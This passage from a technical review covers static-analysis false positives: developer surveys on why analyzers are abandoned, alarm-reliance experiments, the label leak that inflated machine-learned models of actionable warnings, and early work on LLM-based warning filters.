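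Subtraction gives only a rough estimate of the false share, because the percentage that developers leave unfixed applies to true warnings, not to all warnings. If developers fix 70% of the true warnings and none of the false ones, a 50% fix rate means that 71% of the warnings are true and 29% are false. If they fix only 60% of the true ones, which is plausible because races often start in other people's code, 17% are false. Samples of ignored warnings also suggested a false share of around 20%. Nobody could measure it exactly, because sometimes neither the programmer nor the reviewer could tell whether a race was real, even after hours of work.

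Facebook finds observed misses through security reviews, investigations of serious incidents and its bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to report security holes. By 2019 it had counted about 11 for Zoncolan. A fault counts as a miss only if Zoncolan already had a category for it, so the low count doesn't show that the tool caught nearly everything. Over six months Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook knew about, more than either manual reviews or the bounty programme found. If it found its 333 severe issues in those same six months, other methods found more than 400, and nearly all of those must have been of kinds that Zoncolan didn't look for.

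The number of observed misses also depends on how hard other people look for bugs. If Facebook closed its bounty programme, Zoncolan would have fewer observed misses without being any better. Observed misses are more useful as individual cases, because each one gives the tool's developers something specific to fix. For RacerD, Facebook knew of three races that had reached production during a large project, and traced all three to errors in the tool. It also received one report of a race that RacerD had supposedly missed in code review, but RacerD had posted a warning that the developer misunderstood.

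## Why developers stop using these tools: interviews, surveys and alarm experiments

The developer who misread RacerD's warning had a problem other than too many false positives, which people usually blame when an analyzer fails. In interviews and surveys, developers complain at least as much about unclear messages and badly chosen default checks as about false positives. Former users at Microsoft mostly gave other reasons for stopping. Experiments with other kinds of alarm show that false alarms can make people slower and less accurate, but the experiments don't show when people would switch an alarm off.

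### Twenty interviews

*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Sixteen worked at one large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. After answering questions about their past use of analyzers, most used a tool while thinking aloud. Those who couldn't show the researchers their own code ran FindBugs on an open-source project. At the end, the developers drew or described the tool they would like.

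The researchers sorted the remarks by topic and counted how many participants had something good or bad to say about each:

| Topic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 10 | 19 |
| Customizing the tool | 3 | 17 |
| Fit with the developer's workflow | 7 | 15 |
| Output, including false positives | 7 | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 7 | 9 |

False positives are counted under "output", together with long lists and poor presentation, so they have no separate total. Some participants said that false positives would bother them less if the tool presented its results better. One developer said that a long FindBugs list looked like "a bunch of junk to sift through" because the warnings came without context. That complaint could be about precision or layout.

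The most common complaint was that warnings didn't explain what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do instead. Google's warning about `%d` was correct but had the same problem. Participants also wanted to be able to set a warning aside for a while, and one was afraid to turn a check off in case he forgot to turn it back on.

All 20 participants had used analyzers and thought them beneficial, so we learn more from the interviews about what annoys users than about why people quit. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that they described their research goals at the start of each session, which may have prompted some of the complaints. They didn't ask what false-positive rate people would accept.

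### What Microsoft's developers complained about

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, and 375 (19%) answered. Each could pick up to five complaints from a list of 15 and rank them. A complaint scored 1 point whenever somebody ranked it first, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on. These had the highest scores:

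1. The wrong checks are on by default.
2. The warning messages are bad.
3. There are too many false positives.
4. The tool is too slow.
5. It doesn't suggest fixes.
6. It is difficult to fit into the workflow.

The score mixes how many people had a complaint with how strongly they felt about it. If 20 people rank one complaint first and 60 people rank another third, both complaints score 20. The overall ranking therefore doesn't show whether bad defaults bothered more people than false positives did.

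The first and third complaints also overlap. Developers gave the example of default checks that enforce a naming convention or flag spelling mistakes in comments. Such a warning can be correct and still be an effective false positive. Unwanted warnings, whether incorrect or just irrelevant, were probably the biggest complaint. A team can switch off an irrelevant check in a minute, but making an analysis more precise may take months.

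Some of the answers match Facebook's experience with the timing of Infer's warnings. Only 10% of respondents wanted to run an analyzer in the nightly build, compared with 25% who wanted it at every compile and 24% just before sending a change for review. About three-quarters would wait no more than a few minutes for results.

### Who had actually stopped

Only 9% of the respondents had used an analyzer and then stopped, which is about 34 people if everyone answered the question. They gave three main reasons:

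- 24% said their team no longer required it.
- 21% couldn't find an analyzer that suited them, about half of them because of their programming language.
- 18% had moved to a team or company that didn't use one.

That is about eight, seven and six people. If these were the most common reasons, at most about six people named false positives. But Christakis and Bird still list "High false positive rates lead to disuse" among their findings. They support this with the complaint ranking and one developer's comment that many people ignored the team's analyzer because of false positives.

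That comment does point to a weakness in the 9% figure. A developer who leaves an analyzer running but never reads its warnings hasn't stopped using it by the survey's definition, yet the warnings are just as useless. So the survey could have missed much of the harm from false positives.

A further 30% of respondents said they didn't use analyzers at all. Even if that group includes everyone who had stopped, about 70% of the non-users had apparently never started. Experience with false positives can't be why those people didn't use the tools, although the tools' reputation might be.

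### The false-positive rate people say they accept

Christakis and Bird also asked for the highest false-positive rate that respondents would tolerate:

| False-positive rate | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

They advise toolmakers to aim for a false-positive rate no higher than 15–20%. By their own figures, 15% is already too high for just over half of developers, and 20% is too high for about three-quarters. Even more would find Coverity's danger level of 30% unacceptable.

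Developers don't follow these limits closely in practice. The oVirt-engine project kept running Coverity even though 44% of its warnings were marked false. Facebook's developers ignored Infer's nightly list, although its false-positive rate was supposedly under 20%. Developers who answer "15%" in a survey also don't have a particular tool, fault or deadline in mind.

The answers also depend on the question. Of the 15 complaints, "misses too many issues" came second to last. But when respondents had to choose between fewer false positives and fewer missed faults, they split almost evenly, with 49.3% preferring fewer false positives. One explanation is that developers see false positives but rarely learn of misses, so they don't think of misses as an annoyance until somebody asks.

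Developers' stated priorities for analyzers also differ from the problems that cause the most trouble. Christakis and Bird classified 256 serious incidents in 17 Microsoft services and found that 65% were reliability errors. Developers had ranked reliability ninth among 13 kinds of issue they wanted analyzers to find. They may have ranked it low because they expected little from analyzers, since only 30% thought one could have caught the reliability errors they ran into.

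### Correct warnings that nobody wants to fix

A later case at Microsoft suggests that improving a tool's accuracy can achieve little. *Understanding Why and Predicting When Developers Adhere to Code-Quality Standards* (Motwani and Brun, 2023) describes a product team that tried a tool with 95% accuracy at detecting violations of an important coding standard. The team considered only about 45% of the correct warnings worth fixing.

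If "95% accuracy" means that 95% of the warnings were correct, then about 43% of warnings were worth fixing. Removing every false positive would have raised that share to 45%. Teams often saw no point in fixing test code or code that wasn't due to ship soon. Sometimes a fix would have made the program slower, so they left the code alone and relied on reviews and extra safety checks.

Motwani and Brun then studied a Microsoft standard that discourages 195 functions in C and C++, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits in the space available. In 162 code repositories, they found about 574,000 uses of either a discouraged function or a recommended replacement, and 84% of those uses were of discouraged functions. Teams followed the standard more often in code under active development than in code borrowed from other projects.

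The 84% is a share of function calls, not of warnings that developers rejected, and some of those calls may be in old code for which nobody ever looked at a warning. The product team's 45% is better evidence because people there judged actual warnings, but it comes from one team and one standard.

### When the team decides

The reasons people at Microsoft gave for no longer using analyzers had a lot to do with their teams. Developers there and elsewhere may have little choice about using one. *Instrumenting Static Analysis Tools on the Desktop*, by Ayewah, Yang and Sielaff, describes Microsoft's "quality gates", which stop code from moving to a higher branch of the codebase until somebody fixes all the warnings from a set of critical checks. In informal interviews, six senior developers all called static analysis worthwhile, and one stressed the need to reduce noise. A developer who dislikes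 a compulsory check can't stop using it, but may suppress its warnings or rewrite code just to make them go away.

Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*, also found that teams strongly influence whether developers use these tools. They surveyed 56 developers, interviewed 11 and examined 176 popular projects on GitHub. Of these projects, 66% had set up an analyzer, but only 37% required contributors to use one. When the researchers asked about analyzers on Reddit, the most common topic in the replies was the difficulty of configuring them, followed by using them because colleagues do.

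In the survey, 56% of developers said they configured their analyzer only at the start of a project, and 16% said they never configured it. This makes bad defaults more serious. An irrelevant check takes a minute to switch off, but if nobody does it in the first week, the check may keep producing unwanted warnings for years.

Vassallo and colleagues' respondents said they chose which warnings to look at mainly by severity, then by team policy. This is also self-report, and the severity label was linked to the time before a fix in only one of the five projects that used Coverity. The researchers gave respondents a list of five likely factors that didn't include the false-positive rate. They also couldn't have learned why people give up on analyzers, because they discarded the two responses from people who didn't use any.

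Some developers tolerate many false positives. In *Rising Tolerance for Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls that when he worked on analyzers as a graduate student, everyone assumed that nobody would use one with a high false-positive rate. By 2017 he had noticed people in various projects working through masses of false positives in case some were real. He quotes a user who said that a very expensive tool missed obvious bugs and flagged sound code, both seemingly at random, but was still worthwhile if it caught bugs that people missed.

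Under the break-even rule, people should behave this way when a missed bug does serious harm. The source is only a blog post, with no figures and no named projects. One reader thought he recognized the tool and called it "the bane of my existence", so people evidently keep using analyzers they can't stand, and the number of complaints is a poor guide to how many people will stop using a tool.

### Compliance and reliance

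Researchers who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms can set an alarm's error rate and compare groups that work with different versions of it. They distinguish two responses to an alarm, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when the alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency not to act while it is silent. For a code analyzer, compliance would mean dealing with the code it flags, and reliance would mean not searching the rest for the same kind of fault.

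In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If an alarm often sounds for no reason but never misses a real problem, people can still trust it completely when it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge for failures. Reading the gauge took mental arithmetic, such as deciding whether 5,975 was within 800 of 5,500. After practice, there were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group had no help, and each of the others had a spoken alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

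| | No alarm | Perfect | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures announced, of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Accuracy (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") reflects how well a person tells failures from normal readings, and higher is better. Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of trials. In static analysis terms, one had a false-positive rate of 44% (the share of its warnings that were false) and perfect recall, while the other had no false positives and a recall of 20%.

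The students who got false alarms were slower and less accurate than those with no alarm. Students with the miss-prone alarm did not do significantly worse than those with no alarm, and when it sounded, they responded as quickly as students with the perfect alarm. Each group had only eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

These students still acted on 93% of the real alarms, although false alarms are often said to make people ignore real ones. They took longer to respond, averaging 1.69 seconds compared with 0.41 for the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms. That works out to about 3 real failures missed and 11 false alarms accepted per student, so most of their errors came from believing false alarms.

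The students missed three failures after 32 false alarms, or less than one for every ten. That is far below the two good warnings lost per bad one that would justify Coverity's 30% limit, or the nine that would justify Google's 10% limit. But the experiment lasted under an hour, the students were paid, and checking an alarm took seconds. Unlike most developers, they also couldn't switch the alarm off.

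The false alarms also affected reliance, contrary to the simple theory. Students with the false-alarm-prone version had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent, yet they controlled the joystick worse even before any alarm had sounded. Their tracking error averaged 243, compared with about 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people stop trusting the system in general. They also suggest that the students looked at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alarm faster, which would be sensible when 44% of alarms are false.

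### How reliable does an aid have to be?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability below which an aid is worse than none. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies, scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

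Although 70% and Coverity's 30% limit add up to 100%, they measure different things. Reliability here is

**(correct alarms + correct silences) / all occasions**.

The example checker described at the start flagged 18 of 20 faulty locations and correctly left 931 of 980 sound ones unflagged. It was therefore right about 949 of 1,000 locations, a reliability of 95%, which is far above the 70% threshold. Even so, 49 of its 67 warnings (73%) were false.

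The threshold is also uncertain. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and measured how much better or worse people did instead of only whether the difference was significant. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and without them there would have been no threshold to estimate. Both came from the same research group, and one was the gauge experiment.

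They also looked for a link between an aid's precision and how much it helped, but found no reliable one. In a visual search task that St. John and Manes ran in 2002, 77% of one aid's alarms were false, yet students still did significantly better with it than without it. Those students had only one task, whereas people in both studies that found harm had several things to do at once, as a programmer does when a warning interrupts other work. This difference fits the idea that false alarms do more harm when they compete with another task, but the results could also reflect something else about that group's experiments.

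People may also use an aid poorly even when it is rarely wrong. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid with a d′ of 3, which would be right about 93% of the time if it had no bias towards either answer. People combined their own judgment with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people worked together. So making an analyzer more accurate may not be enough to make developers pay attention to it.

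### Which parts rest on experiment

The alarm experiments are good evidence that false alarms can slow people down and leave them worse off than with no aid, at least when they are busy with something else. The claim that false positives make developers abandon analyzers is based on testimony, including Coverity's account of a spiral of distrust. The 15–20% and 30% limits are also based on testimony.

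The evidence on bad timing and unclear messages includes records of what developers did, from Infer's move into code review and Google's rewording of the `%d` warning, though neither was a controlled experiment. Evidence on bad defaults and slow tools again comes mostly from what developers say.

None of these studies gave similar developers the same analyzer with different false-positive rates and recorded who stopped reading the warnings. A large company could run this experiment by randomly assigning teams to a strict or a loose threshold for one checker. Both groups would see the high-scoring warnings, but the teams with the loose threshold would also see many more bad warnings. If those teams fixed fewer of the high-scoring warnings, that would be direct evidence that bad warnings reduce the attention developers give to good ones.

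## Machine-learned models of actionable warnings and the data leak that inflated them

To compare a strict threshold with a loose one, a company needs a score for each warning. The break-even rule also uses such a score, as an estimate of p, the chance that a warning deserves action. Since at least 2008, researchers have tried to estimate p from past warnings. They describe each warning by features such as the kind of fault, the age of the file and the number of lines recently changed. A program then looks for a connection between these features and how developers responded to the warnings, and applies it to new ones.

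By 2020, models of this kind seemed almost perfect. In 2022, researchers discovered that the best-known ones used the answers they were supposed to predict. Without that information, they did only slightly better than chance. Some later models score highly again, but mainly on very small tests or on projects they were trained on.

### Google's model of 2008

Ruthruff and colleagues started with 33 features of FindBugs warnings at Google. Some came from the tool, such as the bug pattern and the priority. Others described the code, such as file length and the indentation of the suspect line. Eighteen measured churn, the amount of code added, changed or deleted in the previous three months. Another was BugRank, Google's own score, which reflected how often earlier warnings from the same pattern had proved false or led to a fix.

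Their method, logistic regression, gives each feature x a weight β, adds up the weighted features and turns the total into a probability:

**P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))**

The weights show that a warning was more likely to be real if programmers had recently added many lines to the file, and more likely to be false if FindBugs had reported nothing in that part of the code for a long time. Developers were also less likely to act on warnings in older files.

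Collecting nearly all the features for every warning would have taken more than five days, mostly to measure churn across whole projects. The researchers therefore computed all 33 for 5% of the warnings, dropped the features that predicted little, and repeated this with more warnings and fewer features. For the model of false positives, this process took under two hours and did not reduce accuracy.

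The model learned from 1,652 warnings that two of Google's triage engineers had judged by hand. A warning counted as actionable if the engineers thought it was real and a developer then fixed the fault. The table compares the model's accuracy on warnings held back from training with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| Question | Share of "yes" | Always giving the more common answer | Model |
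|---|---|---|---|
| Is the warning real? | 76% | 76% | 87% |
| If it is real, will a developer act on it? | 56% | 56% | 72% |
| Will a developer act on it, real or not? | 42% | 58% | 72% |

These are useful gains, but a filter based on the model would still hide some real faults. In one set of tests, a third of the wrong predictions were real faults that the model classified as false warnings. If 24% of the test warnings were false, as in the full sample, the filter would hide about 20% of all warnings, and about one in five of those would be real. Engineers took eight minutes on average to judge a warning, so by the break-even rule, hiding these warnings makes sense only if catching a real fault saves less than about 38 minutes.

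About 10% of the remaining warnings would be false. Ruthruff and colleagues reported 12.5%, which seems to be the model's overall error rate.

BugRank is a weak point in the study. The researchers used its values from the end of May 2007, when the engineers had probably already judged many of the warnings in the sample, so the score may have included some of the verdicts the model was supposed to predict. This can't have mattered much for the first question, because a simpler model without BugRank was still 82–84% accurate.

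### The golden features

Ten years later, Wang and colleagues (2018) collected 116 features from earlier research and removed the ones that didn't help, which left 23 "golden features". No engineer had judged the warnings in the open-source Java projects they used, so they labeled the warnings from the projects' histories. A FindBugs warning counted as actionable if it had disappeared from a later version of the code, and as a false alarm if it was still there.

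They measured success by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen actionable warning higher than a randomly chosen false alarm. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their best method, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), had a median AUC of 0.70 across nine projects.

Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Recognize Actionable Static Code Warnings (is Intrinsically Easy)*, got far better results from the same data. They had 31,058 warnings, 5,675 of them actionable. Their preferred method was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates actionable warnings from false alarms with a flat boundary. Its median AUC was 0.995, and it typically found 96% of the actionable warnings while letting through 2% of the false alarms.

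Five other methods did almost as well, including a random forest. On Derby, a database program, Wang's random forest had scored 0.43, worse than guessing, while Yang's scored 0.997. Yang and colleagues attributed the improvement to different default settings and a different type of SVM, but such a large jump from those changes should have looked suspicious.

Yang and colleagues also wanted to know why such different methods did equally well, so they estimated how many dimensions the data really had. The estimate depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a flat sheet. Each warning had between 39 and 60 features, but the estimates for the nine projects were all below 2. They concluded that the task was intrinsically easy and didn't need complex methods.

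That conclusion doesn't follow from the number of dimensions, which describes how the warnings are spread out but not whether the actionable ones are separate from the rest. For example, red and blue beads can alternate along a string, even though it has only one dimension. When Yang and colleagues plotted their data, the actionable warnings did not separate from the others.

### How the answer got into the features

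Hong Jin Kang, Khai Loong Aw and David Lo found the real reason in *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*. They first reproduced the near-perfect results. Then they examined 50 predictions with LIME, a technique that estimates which features contributed most to a prediction. The same two features were among the top three every time. Both were "warning context" features, which Wang's program calculated like this:

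**warning context = (actionable warnings − false alarms) / all warnings**

The program did this for groups of warnings, such as all those in one file. Grouping them was sensible because warnings in the same file tend to be all good or all bad, which is also why Feedback-Rank worked. But the program counted every warning in the group by its final label, including the warning whose label the model had to predict.

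| Warnings in the file | Warning context | What the model can infer |
|---|---|---|
| One, actionable | (1 − 0) / 1 = +1 | The warning is actionable |
| One, a false alarm | (0 − 1) / 1 = −1 | The warning is a false alarm |
| Three, all false alarms | (0 − 3) / 3 = −1 | All three are false alarms |
| Three, one of them actionable | (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33 | Two of the three are false alarms |

The feature is the answer when a file has only one warning. It also narrows down the answer in a file with mixed warnings, and calculating it for a single function could narrow the answer further.

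Nobody could have calculated this feature in practice, because it required code that had not been written yet. The test used warnings from January 2014, and their labels depended on which ones had disappeared two years later.

Five of the 23 golden features had this flaw. To measure its effect, Kang and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

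With all 23 features, the SVM had an average F1 of 0.88. With only the five leaked features, it still scored 0.83.

### The same warnings in training and test

Kang and colleagues found a second flaw when they tried a simpler method, a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the training warnings most similar to a new one and copies their majority label. Using a single neighbour is usually risky, because that neighbour may be unusual. Here the F1 score rose from 0.68 with ten neighbours to 0.84 with one, because the closest neighbour in the training data was often the same warning.

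The training data contained every warning in an earlier version of each project, and the test data contained every warning in the January 2014 version. A warning left unchanged between the two versions was therefore in both sets, and it had the same label in each because the researchers had labeled both versions by comparing them with the same later one. Kang and colleagues wrote a program that only looked for a training warning with the same bug pattern in the same class (a unit of Java code) and copied its label, and it scored 0.75. When they removed the repeated warnings, the test set shrank from 15,695 warnings to 2,615.

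The table shows the SVM's average scores before and after each flaw was removed. The middle column is the score for calling every warning actionable.

| Data | F1 of the model | F1 of calling everything actionable | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Without leaked features | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Without repeated warnings | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Without either | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

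Removing only the repeated warnings made no difference, because the leaked features still revealed the answers. With both flaws removed, the model had a lower F1 than a rule that requires no model. Kang and colleagues also report a score of 0.52 for that rule, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The middle column changes because F1 depends on how many warnings are actionable. In the original test data, an average of 14.1% of each project's warnings were actionable. Calling every warning actionable gives a precision of 14.1% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 0.25. Accuracy would have been even more misleading, since calling every warning a false alarm would be right about 86% of the time. Many of the repeated warnings were long-standing false alarms, so removing them raised the actionable share and therefore the F1 from calling every warning actionable.

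Kang and colleagues then rebuilt the five features using only what a developer could have known at the time. The model's F1 was 0.38, lower than the 0.43 from calling every warning actionable. AUC is a fairer test, because calling every warning actionable can get a good F1 without saving developers any work. Kang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.59 in one place and 0.54 in another. The golden features therefore contain some information about which warnings developers act on, but not much.

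### What a vanished warning means

The two-year wait before labeling warnings was also arbitrary, so Kang and colleagues tried four years. The share of actionable warnings rose from 10% to 66% in Derby and from 17% to 91% in JMeter, a testing tool. The model's F1 on Derby rose from 0.06 to 0.72, although calling every warning actionable would have scored 0.80. The code, warnings and method were the same, so a researcher could make the model look useless or fairly good by choosing a different date.

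They also checked whether vanished warnings had disappeared because somebody fixed the fault. Two of them independently read the code changes behind 1,357 such warnings, and then settled their disagreements:

| Judgment | Warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody fixed the fault | 660 | 49% |
| Unclear | 520 | 38% |
| False alarm | 176 | 13% |

They also give the first share as 47%, the figure quoted at the start. The large "unclear" group matters more than that difference. In one typical case, FindBugs had flagged a slow way of creating a number, and the warning disappeared when a programmer changed what the whole passage of code did. Nobody can tell whether the programmer had noticed the warning, so the true share of deliberate fixes could be anywhere from 49% to 87%. Noise detectors, which the FindBugs developers used to estimate how many warnings disappear by chance, might have narrowed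 that range.

Warnings that stayed in the code are just as hard to interpret. Some projects keep a list of FindBugs warnings to suppress, which suggests that somebody reviewed them and found them wrong or unimportant. In 11 projects with such a list, it covered a median of 18% of the remaining warnings. The share ranged from 0% to 96%, probably in large part because projects use their lists differently. Developers may never have read the warnings that weren't listed, yet they are all labelled as false alarms.

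Wrong labels caused part of the model's poor performance after the repair. When Kang and colleagues kept only the actionable warnings they had confirmed by hand, the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.66. The F1 was 0.61, slightly better than the 0.57 from calling every warning actionable. Keeping only confirmed false alarms didn't help.

### A second attempt on the cleaned data

Yang's and Kang's teams then worked together on a better model, described in *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (Yedida, Kang and colleagues, 2022). They used 768 of the hand-checked warnings from eight projects, training on the earlier warnings in each project and testing on the later ones, as a developer would have to. The previous SVM had a median AUC of 0.41 in this test, while the new method had a median of 0.92 and perfect scores on four projects.

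The model was a small neural network with several additions meant to handle irregular data. One created artificial training examples between similar real ones. Another surrounded each example of the rarer class with copies, so that the more common class wouldn't dominate training. A third threw away about 90% of the labels and gave each small cluster of warnings its most common remaining label. The researchers also tuned the network's settings automatically.

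The median of 0.92 gives every project equal weight, although most of the test sets were tiny:

| Project | Warnings in the test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | 1 or 2 | 1.00 |
| Cassandra | 4 | 1.00 |
| JMeter | 4 | 0.83 |
| Commons | 5 | 1.00 |
| Lucene-Solr | 6 | 0.75 |
| Ant | 7 | 1.00 |
| Tomcat | 37 | 0.68 |
| Derby | 92 | 0.57 |

All four perfect scores came from test sets of seven warnings or fewer. If two of Cassandra's four warnings were actionable, random scores would rank those two above the others one time in six. Tomcat and Derby had more than 80% of the test warnings and the lowest scores. Weighted by number of test warnings, the projects' average AUC is about 0.66, the same as Kang and colleagues got from the old SVM after cleaning the labels.

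On Derby the model kept 94% of the actionable warnings, but it also kept 79% of the others. A developer who used it as a filter would still have to read most of the non-actionable warnings.

Yedida and colleagues argue that their method works even with very little data, because the smallest projects had the best scores. A simpler explanation is that small test sets produce extreme scores by chance. In the same comparison, a version that used conventional learning methods and all the labels scored 0.85 on Tomcat and 0.76 on Derby, well above the version they recommend. These results suggest that clean labels make the task feasible, but the evidence for this particular method is weak.

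### Telling fixed warnings from real bugs

Checking labels by hand takes too long for large datasets. In *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough*, Zhipeng Xue, Zhipeng Gao and colleagues tried to automate the check with weak supervision, which trains a model on labels that come from rough rules and are sometimes wrong. They ran the analyzers Infer and Flawfinder on the histories of 394 popular C projects. By the usual definition, 1,889 warnings were actionable and 39,052 were false alarms.

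Their rules look at the change that made a warning disappear and award points for two kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| The programmer's note on the change mentions this kind of fault | 3 |
| The note mentions the variable or function in the warning | 2 |
| The note contains only a general word such as "fix" | 1 |
| The new code is a usual repair for this kind of fault | 2 |
| The new code is only in the place where a repair would go | 1 |

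A warning's score is the highest score that applies from the note plus the highest from the code. A warning with two or more points counts as a likely real bug. In one case, Infer reported that a program never closed a network connection. The programmer's note mentioned "socket leakage", and the change added a line to close the connection, so the warning got the full five points.

Three experienced developers checked a sample of 200 warnings that were actionable by the usual definition and found that 39 (19.5%) were real bugs. They also checked a sample of 200 that the rules had picked out, and 159 (79.5%) were real. The developers may have agreed with the rules too readily because they read the same notes and code changes that the rules use, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

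The 19.5% is far below the 49% in the FindBugs study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies covered different tools and programming languages, and Kang and colleagues had a separate category for unclear cases.

The rules picked only 287 of the 1,889 warnings. If the samples are typical, about 230 of those 287 were real bugs, out of roughly 370 in the whole set, so the rules missed more than a third of the real bugs. Perhaps this was often because a programmer had written an uninformative note. A model trained on these labels may learn to undervalue bugs that programmers fix without comment.

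Xue and colleagues used the labels to train a model that ranks warnings. In test lists of 1,000 warnings, it ranked a likely real bug first about 36% of the time, compared with 7–9% for models that used the golden features without the leaked ones. But the rules also determined which warnings counted as likely bugs in the test, so the result partly measures how well the model learned the rules.

A trial on six other projects avoided that problem. Xue and colleagues reported the ten highest-ranked Infer warnings from each project to its developers, who confirmed 27 of the 60 as real bugs. That is a good yield from a list of 2,197 warnings, but 55% of the top warnings were unconfirmed, well above the 30% false positive rate that Coverity considered dangerous. The researchers didn't submit the first ten warnings in Infer's own order for comparison, so we don't know how much the ranking helped.

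Some of the confirmed bugs were not worth fixing. The developers of xrdp, a remote desktop program, agreed that the program stored values it never used, but said this "does not matter". A warning correctly labeled as a real bug may therefore not be one that developers want to see. In Google's data, triage engineers decided whether a warning was real, and developers' later behavior showed whether they would act on it, so Ruthruff and colleagues could build a model for each question.

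### Models that fail on unfamiliar projects

Aladics, Ferenc and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Static Code Analysis Reports*, used just over a million warnings from 102 Java projects. They again treated a warning as actionable if a later change had dealt with it, and 13% of the warnings were actionable. Their model works from the warning message, the suspect line and the 25 lines of code on either side, and needs no hand-made features.

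In the first test, they trained it on a random 80% of the warnings and tested it on the rest. In the second, they trained it on 80% of the projects and tested it on the others.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random warnings | 91% | 87% | 0.89 |
| Unfamiliar projects | 41% | 25% | 0.31 |

The two F1 scores nearly match those for the golden features before and after the repair, but the cause is different. Aladics and colleagues had removed duplicate warnings, but a random split can still put warnings from nearby lines in both the training and test sets. Two warnings ten lines apart share 41 of the 51 lines in the model's input. If developers cleaned up one, they probably cleaned up the other too, so the model may do well just by recognizing the file. GPT-5, which was given at most 15 labelled examples and so had little to memorize, scored about the same in both tests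 (0.27 and 0.25), though on only 100 warnings.

The published scores imply that about 18% of the warnings in the unfamiliar projects were actionable. Of the warnings the model selected, 41% were actionable, more than twice that rate, so a team could use it to decide what to read first. Used as a filter, it would hide three-quarters of the warnings that developers acted on. Its F1 was hardly better than the roughly 0.30 that would come from calling every warning actionable.

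A company would train such a model on past warnings from its own projects and apply it to new warnings from those projects. Neither test matches this use. A random split is too easy because it mixes past and future warnings, and an unfamiliar project is probably too hard. Kang and colleagues' repaired test, which used only new warnings from the same project, is closer, and the models did poorly on it.

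The choice of score can also mislead. Deshapriya, Licorish and Woodford (2026) argue in *Using machine learning approaches to classify false-positives generated by static analysis tools* that the score should depend on the model's purpose. For a model meant to catch false positives, they recommend F1, with false positives rather than actionable warnings as the cases to find. This choice greatly affects the score when most warnings are false positives. If 14.1% of warnings are actionable, a filter that hides every warning catches all the false positives with 86% precision, for an F1 of 0.92.

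Deshapriya and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for evaluating a model meant to keep the good warnings. It is the average of the share of good warnings and the share of bad warnings that the model classifies correctly. A filter that hides every warning scores 50%, no better than random guessing.

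## Language models that filter static-analysis warnings

The learned filters mostly relied on how developers had treated earlier warnings, and they did badly on unfamiliar projects. A large language model (LLM) can instead read the code and work out whether the reported fault could happen, so it needs no history of past warnings. In a study at Tencent, the best LLM-based method removed 94–98% of the false positives but also dropped 12–25% of the real bugs. EVIDENT, a system in which the model prepares the case and a program analyzer decides, kept all 40 real bugs but removed only 49–64% of the false positives.

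### How a model judges a warning

The model typically receives the warning, the suspect code and a question about whether the fault is real. Agrawal and Ahi (2025), in *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*, also include the data's path through the program and the name of the rule that triggered the warning. The model labels each warning "true positive" or "false positive" and gives its reasons, and the filter drops those labeled "false positive".

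The Java code below is a variant of a test case that Xiong and Zhang (2026) discuss in *Sifting the Noise*:

```java
Map<String, String> settings = new HashMap<>();
settings.put("greeting", "hello");
settings.put("name", request.getHeader("name"));
String word = settings.get("greeting");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + word);
```

The last line runs a command, so text from the request, which an attacker can control, must never reach it. The analyzers CodeQL and Semgrep both warn about the original case because user data goes into the map and a value comes out, and they don't track which key the data was stored under. A language model can determine from the code that `word` is always "hello".

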